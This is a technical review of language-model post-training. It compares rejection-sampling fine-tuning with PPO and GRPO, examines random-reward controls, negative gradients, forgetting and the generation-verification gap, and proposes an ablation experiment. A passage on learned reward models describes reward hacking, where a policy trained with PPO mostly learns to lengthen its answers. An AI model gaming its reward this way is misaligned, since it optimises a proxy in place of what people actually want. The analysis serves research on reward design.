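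Their sampling settings help explain this. They changed the temperature and excluded the least likely tokens, which kept many errors out of the training data. If a program has 500 places where only one token will do, and the model has a 0.1% chance of error at each, it writes a program without these errors 61% of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 78%, without any information about which programs work. Changing the temperature of the original model at test time achieved much less, with scores between 41.3% and 43.5%.

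Zhang and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning, so their result can't be expressed as a share of its gain. They also chose sampling settings that made the method work well. An ablation would have to sample the unselected answers with the same settings as the RFT data.

Random scores provide a similar control for a policy gradient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, or 74% of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. Random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer contest.

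Researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation is that clipping amplifies a habit the model already has, such as reasoning in computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. Another explanation is that the model saw the test problems in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds that performance on newly generated arithmetic problems improved steadily only with correct rewards and collapsed with inverted rewards.

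A third explanation depends on what the starting model can already do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that a prompt can elicit useful behavior even when rewards are assigned by coin toss, and that some random updates then reinforce it. Random scores can also reduce accuracy, as in Chaudhry's single run, where greedy accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%.

The starting model is therefore sometimes the wrong zero point. A fairer measure of what the judge's information adds replaces it with a control:

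$$S_{\text{control}} = \frac{\text{ablated} - \text{control}}{\text{full} - \text{control}}.$$

If RFT had gained 26 points in the Qwen case, its ordinary share would be 26/29.1, or 89%. Measured from the random-reward run, its share would be 4.6/7.7, or 60%. The 88% that RAFT recovered in the mathematics experiment may be inflated in the same way, because it came from the same Qwen model. But RAFT also recovered 84% on a Llama model, and random rewards have done little for that family, so this effect can't explain every high share.

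### Whether negative gradients account for the rest

This argument is shorter:

- Full reinforcement learning scores higher than RFT.
- The two differ only in the negative gradient.
- The remaining gap is therefore the effect of the negative gradient.

The logic is sound, but it is rare for the negative gradient to be the only difference. The table lists what else usually changes.

| Factor | Typical RFT | Typical PPO or GRPO | How to match it |
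|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh rate | once, or a few rounds | every batch | use one sampling schedule |
| Samples | a fixed set, from which selection discards many | new answers at every step | draw the same number per prompt |
| Optimizer steps | several passes over the kept answers | few updates per batch | fix the number of updates |
| Learning rate | chosen for SFT | chosen for reinforcement learning | give each method equal tuning |
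| KL penalty | none | often present | use the same penalty, or none |
| Prompt weights | depend on how many answers the developer keeps | depend on the spread of scores | equalize the expected weights |
| Clipping | none | present, though sometimes inactive | apply the same rule |

These differences can be large. On the curated prompts in Chaudhry's study, GRPO used five times the learning rate of RFT. Chaudhry had preregistered the prediction that any remaining gap between the methods could come only from negative samples, relative rewards, samples from the current policy and repeated exploration. That list already includes four possible causes, and GRPO also ended up drawing more samples than RFT.

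A researcher can vary the refresh rate by degrees while leaving the rest of the update unchanged. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang and Chen, 2026) analyzes a version of REINFORCE that draws new samples every S gradient steps. With S = 1, it is ordinary REINFORCE. With a large S, each stage moves the model toward a fixed, reward-weighted set of samples, as expert iteration does.

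A researcher can change prompt weights unintentionally. For example, switching to GRPO's prompt weights while adding wrong answers to RFT makes two changes to the method.

In some experiments, performance fell sharply when negatives were removed from otherwise similar runs, which is good evidence that negatives can matter. These experiments don't establish how much of a given gap negatives explain, because removing them also altered prompt weights in most of the runs, and in a few it left a flawed reward unchecked.

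### Fresh samples and forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) independently varied whether training used negative gradients and where the answers came from. They mainly measured forgetting, the loss of existing skills when a model learns a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks.

| Answers used in training | No negative gradient | Negative gradient |
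|---|---|---|
| Current model's own | REINFORCE on correct answers only | GRPO |
| Fixed, from outside the model | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

REINFORCE on correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did. SimPO forgot about as much as SFT, despite its negative gradient. REINFORCE and GRPO, which both used the model's own answers, also reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the source of the answers matters for forgetting and the negative gradient does not. This contradicts an explanation Lai and colleagues had proposed the same year, that negative examples reduce forgetting.

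Further tests suggest that the learned distribution matters more for forgetting than the algorithm that produced it. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell whether a digit was odd or even, accepting any digit of the correct parity as an answer. The KL divergence on the new task predicted how much the network forgot about clothing with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.71 in their language-model experiments.

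They also worked out which correct labels would change the small network least. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of accuracy on the new task and forgetting. Good samples were therefore enough to pass on the benefit, although producing them had required reinforcement learning.

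A lemma in the same paper shows that, among policies that always answer a prompt correctly, the closest to the current policy is the current policy restricted to its correct answers. Its KL divergence from the current policy is log(1/p), where p is the current success rate, or 1.61 nats when p is 20%. RFT on correct answers trains the student to copy this closest policy, so it should cause little forgetting as long as the student copies it well.

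The experiment does not isolate the effect of staleness. Its fixed answers came from outside the model, so the comparison changed both the source of the answers and their freshness. RFT trains a model on its own old answers, which Shenfeld and colleagues did not test. Their finding about negative gradients concerns forgetting, and these gradients may still help a model learn the new task.

### Prompt filtering as a hidden cause

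In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because methods such as GRPO ignore prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. If so, a researcher could mistake an effect of prompt selection for an effect of negative gradients.

Lu and colleagues tested the idea on models that take images as input, using two tasks: image classification and locating an object from a description. The model answered every training item eight times. They called an item easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on the correct labels for different subsets and GRPO on the full training set. The table gives average accuracy on four test sets that differ from the training data.

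| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, all items | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| GRPO, all items | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| SFT, medium items | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| SFT, easy and medium items | 59.4% | 62.1% |

Filtering removed GRPO's advantage over SFT and then reversed it. Hard items caused most of the harm. When the 7B model trained on hard images alone, its accuracy on artistic images of the same kinds of objects fell by 14 points. Hard items also produced larger gradients, so a small number of them could dominate training. On ordinary test images, SFT on the full set was still more accurate than GRPO, at 93.7% versus 90.8% for the 7B model.

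These results explain a gap between SFT on given labels and GRPO, but they explain a gap between RFT and GRPO poorly. SFT on given labels can train the model toward an answer it never produced in eight attempts. RFT with a correctness check can train on a prompt only if the model succeeds at least once, so it automatically leaves out most hard prompts. The only filtering left is to remove the easy prompts, and SFT did better here when it kept them. Consistent with this, Chaudhry's curated prompts brought RFT no benefit.

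### Whether the gain comes from judging being easier

People can often recognize a good poem that they could not have written. Applied to RLHF, the argument runs as follows:

- Judging an answer is easier than demonstrating a good one.
- RFT and full reinforcement learning both learn from a judge, and both can improve on a model trained on demonstrations.
- The ease of judging therefore causes the gain.

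A comparison of RFT with full reinforcement learning can't show how much of the gain comes from the judge's selection and how much from practice on the model's own answers, because both arms use the same judge and the same model's samples. Suppose RFT gains 16 points and PPO gains 20. Selection could account for 15 of the shared 16 points and practice for 1, or the other way round, and the two scores would be the same. Separating the two causes requires arms that change the judge or the source of the samples.

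In one arm of AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues trained the SFT model further on the answer that people preferred in each pair, without a reward model. This lowered its win rate with human raters from 44.3% to 37.9%, whereas RFT, which used a reward model fitted to the same choices, scored about the same as the SFT model.

The reward model was useful because it could apply what it had learned from people's choices to new answers, but it also selected more strongly. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two answers is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above. RFT also had twice as many instructions. A fairer test would have the reward model choose between the same two answers that people saw.

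An experiment can change the judge without adding human labels. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model checks its own solutions several times and trains on those it accepts. This improved accuracy on mathematics, science and code without reference answers. A model's own judgment can therefore provide some useful selection, but separating the effect of selection from that of training on its own solutions requires a comparison with training on unselected samples.

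Lu and colleagues provide a rough test of whether the source of the samples matters. They trained 3B and 7B students on mathematics and science problems with images, using correct answers either from a larger model, GLM-4.5, or from the student itself. The 3B and 7B students averaged 48.5% and 53.9% with the larger model's answers, 47.6% and 53.2% with their own, and 48.1% and 53.1% with GRPO. For each student, the methods differ by less than one point. Without scores for the starting models, these small differences could mean either that the source hardly matters or that none of the methods taught the students much.

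### The generation-verification gap

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied the value of a reward model more directly in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They ask why a reward model would help, since all its information about human preferences comes from the comparison data and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgments. They prove that training directly on the comparisons and training through a reward model have the same solution if optimization is exact and the policy and the reward model can express the same functions.

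In practice the results differed. Swamy and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, either offline or online. The offline models were trained on the original comparisons. For the online models, the researchers sampled 25 answers to each prompt from a policy, ranked them with a reward model trained only on those same comparisons, and trained on the best and worst. As judged by GPT-4o, the online models' win rate was 10 to 12 points higher at every size of preference dataset.

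They then tested several explanations:

| Possible reason for the online advantage | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra samples make optimization easier | nearly triple the online training data | almost no improvement |
| The online arm controls drift better | use the same form of KL penalty in both arms | the gap remained |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | train only on comparisons of the SFT model's answers | online training still improved the offline DPO model |
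| Reward models handle unfamiliar answers better | compare their accuracy on familiar answers too | they were better on both |

Swamy and colleagues favor a different explanation, the generation-verification gap. A rule for recognizing good summaries may be simpler than a rule for writing them, so a model can learn the recognition rule from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are best according to some simple rule of this kind. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among sampled summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

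If online training has an advantage because judging is easier than writing, that advantage should disappear when judging is no easier. Two experiments tested this prediction. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online training raised the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the other, summaries were scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. A judge would have to know that person's summary to apply this score, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement here, although further offline training still raised the score slightly.

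Both tests changed more than the generation-verification gap. A two-word summary has far fewer possible wordings, so the SFT model may already sample the best ones often enough. ROUGE-L is hard to predict from a post alone, and a poor reward model would also make online training useless. The results are consistent with the gap as the explanation, but they don't rule out better coverage or a worse reward model.

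Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of the supporting evidence. The reward that DPO builds into a policy can also be used to judge answers, but it is often less accurate than an ordinary reward model. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy need not learn to write good answers in order to recognize them, contrary to one explanation for the lower accuracy. A policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one while raising the total probability of correct answers by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = β, a correct answer that started at one in a million could stay below three in a million.

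Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit each point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. A DPO-style judge built on Pythia-1B distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but it could not produce a single valid route. They attribute the usual weakness of such judges to their sensitivity to exact wording, since raising the score of one answer may not raise the score of a paraphrase.

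This removes one argument for the generation-verification gap, but the online advantage remains. It also does not change the comparison between RFT and PPO. Both of Swamy and colleagues' arms used DPO, so both had negative gradients. The arms differed in the judge and the answers, and the answers seem to have mattered. When all the comparisons came from the SFT model, using a reward model to rank new samples from that model gave roughly the same result as offline DPO. Results improved when the samples came from the policy that offline DPO had already trained.

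### Why studies disagree about RFT

With these distinctions, the conflicting results are easier to reconcile.

| Comparison | Result for the method without negatives | Circumstances that help explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, mathematics | 84% to 99% of GRPO's gain | new samples every round, very many problems |
| Chaudhry, counting problems | 0% to 27% of GRPO's gain on curated prompts | one or three rounds, 73 prompts |
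| Venkatkrishna and colleagues, judging code | about 12 to 13 points behind GRPO | different prompt weights, learning rate and KL penalty |
| Dubois and colleagues, following instructions | 13% of PPO's gain with human judges | one round, imperfect copying of best-of-n |
| *RAFT*, dialogue | 99% to 110% of PPO's gain | new samples every round, PPO trained only an adapter |

Sampling frequency and the number of prompts probably interact. In Chaudhry's study, a GRPO run with 100 prompts returned to each one 24 times on average and drew eight new answers each time, while RFT reused the same kept answers. This repetition would be less of a handicap with a large supply of problems or with new samples at every step. Chaudhry notes that Xiong and colleagues drew prompts from about 860,000 problems. Chaudhry did not test new samples at every step and says that the two studies therefore don't contradict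 each other.

Fresh samples can't be the whole explanation, because RAFT also had them in the code-judging experiment. Prompt weighting is a plausible reason RAFT fell short there, since capping the answers per prompt made a large difference.

The result also depends on the reinforcement-learning baseline, as the contrast between PPO and RLOO showed. It depends on the starting model too, because when a model improves with almost any training, every method achieves a large share of reinforcement learning's gain. A single figure for how close RFT comes to reinforcement learning would average over these choices and would change with the selection of studies.

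### From checkers to learned reward models

Much of the evidence about negative gradients comes from mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer. Applying this evidence to RLHF assumes that a learned reward model behaves like such a program, but an important difference between the two is their error rate.

Take two sampled answers, and let g and b be the gradients of log π for the better and the worse one. Suppose that the judge prefers the better answer with probability a. Training on the preferred answer alone gives an average update of

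$$a\,g + (1-a)\,b = \tfrac{1}{2}(g+b) + \big(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)(g-b).$$

If the preferred answer gets a weight of +½ and the other gets −½, only the last term, (a − ½)(g − b), remains. Dropping the negative weight therefore adds ½(g + b), which makes both answers more likely regardless of quality. With a perfect judge (a = 1), the useful term and the extra term both have a coefficient of 0.5. With a judge that is right 70% of the time (a = 0.7), which is typical of the reward models behind InstructGPT, the useful term's coefficient falls to 0.2 while the extra term's stays at 0.5.

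The extra term only adds noise to the update on fresh samples, but it changes the average update on old ones. Losing the negatives should therefore hurt RFT on old samples more with a reward model as the judge than with a reliable checker. This is consistent with the experiment by Ahmadian and colleagues, where adding noise to the scores hurt RAFT more than RLOO even with fresh samples.

Reward models also have systematic preferences that a checker lacks. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a score for being close to a target length, and ran PPO on LLaMA-7B models in three settings. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, as judged by AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

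| Training or selection | Open-ended questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO on length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO on length, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of 8 answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

With 500 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so PPO did about equally well with either score. On the open-ended questions, longer answers accounted for 98% of the increase in the reward model's score. If RFT matched PPO in such a setting, it might have learned the same preference for length and little else. By contrast, checking the final answer to a mathematics problem doesn't reward length by itself.

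Training on the length score can also add something that selecting by it does not. On open-ended questions, annotators preferred the length-trained model's answers, which averaged 118 tokens, to the longest of eight samples, which averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition and made it more descriptive instead. Removing the penalty eliminated nearly all of the gain in dialogue. The KL penalty is commonly dropped when training with checkers, but that does not mean it can be dropped when training with a crude reward model.

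The judge also affects which prompts RFT trains on. With a checker, RFT can skip a prompt if none of the sampled answers is correct, but with a reward model it normally keeps the highest-scored answer even if all of them are bad. Results on verifiable rewards are therefore a good source of hypotheses for RLHF, but the size of an effect can change with the judge.

### A design that would separate the causes

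Separating these causes requires several arms that start from the same model, use the same prompts and otherwise differ as little as possible. The arms in the table use 8,000 prompts. Most draw 16 answers per prompt and make 2,000 updates on batches of 64 answers. The two arms that choose between a pair of answers share a smaller budget.

| Arm | Answers from | Judge | Fresh samples | Negative weights | Answers drawn | Updates |
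|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected answers | starting model | none | no | no | 128,000 | 2,000 |
| Random scores | current model | coin flip | yes | yes | 128,000 | 2,000 |
| Old samples, positive only | starting model | main judge | no | no | 128,000 | 2,000 |
| Old samples with negatives | starting model | main judge | no | yes | 128,000 | 2,000 |
| Fresh samples, positive only | current model | main judge | yes | no | 128,000 | 2,000 |
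| Fresh samples with negatives | current model | main judge | yes | yes | 128,000 | 2,000 |
| Another model's answers | other model | main judge | no | no | 128,000 | 2,000 |
| Human choice of two | starting model | people | no | no | 16,000 | 250 |
| Reward model's choice of two | starting model | reward model | no | no | 16,000 | 250 |

Every arm would run once with a checker as the main judge and once with a reward model, except the two arms that choose between pairs, which would run only with the reward model. In the reward-model runs, people would rate the finished models, because the reward model's own score can't reveal overoptimization.

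The answer weights need to give each prompt the same importance in both arms of a pair. With a checker, the positive-only arms give correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0, and the arms with negatives subtract the average score of the other 15 answers. With a reward model, an answer's weight is the fraction of the other 15 answers that it beats, and the arms with negatives subtract ½. On fresh samples, both arms of a pair then have the same expected update and the same prompt weights, so the negatives can change only the noise in the update and the effects of that noise.

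All arms would use the same KL penalty and clipping rule, although clipping would act only on samples from an earlier version of the policy. Each arm would get the same number of trials to find its learning rate, since one fixed rate could favor some methods. Positive-only arms would still train on fewer tokens, because some answers have a weight of zero. That difference is part of removing the negatives, so the experimenter should report it and not correct for it.

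The four arms that cross fresh samples with negative weights measure the effect of each, with and without the other, and the interaction between them. The unselected and random arms show how much a model improves without a judge's information. Comparing another model's answers with old samples from the starting model tests whether the source of the answers matters. Comparing the arm where a reward model chooses between pairs with the arm where people choose tests whether the reward model selects as usefully as people do. The comparison would also test each model on repeated attempts and unrelated skills, since methods with the same accuracy can differ on these.

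Chaudhry's study is a good example of deciding in advance what would count as a result. It registered predictions and the outcomes that would refute them. A difference counted only if it was more than twice the spread between seeds and had the same sign on a harder set of problems.

The number of runs needed depends mostly on the interaction. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation s and each arm has m seeds, the difference between two arms has a standard error of s√(2/m), while the interaction, which combines four arms, has a standard error of 2s/√m. The spread in Chaudhry's trained arms ranged from 0.5 to 3.9 points. For an interaction of 2 points to be two standard errors from zero when s = 1.5, each of the four arms needs nine seeds, three times as many as Chaudhry ran.
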